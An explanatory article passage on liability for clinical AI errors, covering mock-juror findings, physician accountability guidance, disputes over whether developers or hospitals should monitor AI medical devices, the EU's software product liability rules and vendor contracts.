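In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and 73% when the AI had found it. The jurors read short written cases, without lawyers or deliberation, but the gap gives radiologists a reason to follow an alert they doubt. Information about the software's error rates made some mock jurors less severe, which gives hospitals another reason to measure those rates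 locally.

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards advised that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations and should be ready to justify following or rejecting them. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this kind of position a "no-win" scenario, because doctors are accountable for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand.

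Discrimination law creates a separate risk. According to AAPM, the medical physicists' association, the US health department wrote when it proposed its rule on clinical algorithms that providers were responsible for their actions even if they hadn't designed an algorithm or didn't know how it worked. The AMA's president at the time objected that "you, solely the clinician, are liable now", Law360 reported. That overstates the final rule, which also covers hospitals and insurers and requires reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination. But a doctor in a small practice may have no compliance department for this.

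### Whether developers should answer for the device

In October 2026, provider groups pressed the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools, according to Vaidya. ATA Action, the American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The AMA had already asked the government to divide liability appropriately and to limit physicians' liability for AI errors.

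Hospitals and medical groups made a similar argument about monitoring in comments to the FDA. They agreed that someone should monitor AI devices after launch but considered it the manufacturer's job, MedTech Dive reported. In a December letter, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked for standards for vendors and developers to evaluate devices after deployment. It added that rural and safety-net hospitals lack resources for this work, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff.

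The association wanted those standards to exclude decision support that isn't legally a device. This would spare hospitals some paperwork, but hospitals may be the only ones testing the excluded products.

Device makers resist a broad duty to monitor. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argues that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after launch. Michigan's experience shows that the patients may change even when the model doesn't. AdvaMed, another industry group, says the FDA's existing powers are enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its routes to market, according to RAPS.

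The FDA's August discussion paper names healthcare institutions, payers and standards bodies as possible monitors alongside developers, according to *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the insurer Medmarc. Sharing the monitoring makes practical sense. A developer can compare results across hundreds of hospitals, but it may not know that one of them has cut its night staff or connected the wrong laboratory feed.

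The provider groups' demand is most justified for faults that a hospital cannot discover, such as unsuitable training data or an update that makes answers worse. It is less justified when a hospital uses a tool on patients outside its intended use or forbids nurses to reject it. Making developers pay for those mistakes would reduce the hospital's incentive to prevent them. Developers facing open-ended liability might also avoid small clinics, where ATA Action says patients without these tools often face a long wait or no care.

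The FDA can require evidence and monitoring from manufacturers, but US courts, legislatures and contracts determine who compensates an injured patient. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) described liability for AI errors as largely unaddressed. The EU has gone further towards holding developers liable. Its revised product liability law expressly covers software, so people injured by defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, which may be difficult if a clinician reviewed the output.

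For now, a US hospital's contract with its vendor may matter more than either side's comments to the FDA. The contract can require the vendor to disclose test results, report updates and cover losses caused by software defects. Large health systems have the lawyers and buying power to negotiate these terms. Rural hospitals may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, and they are also the least able to test the software themselves.
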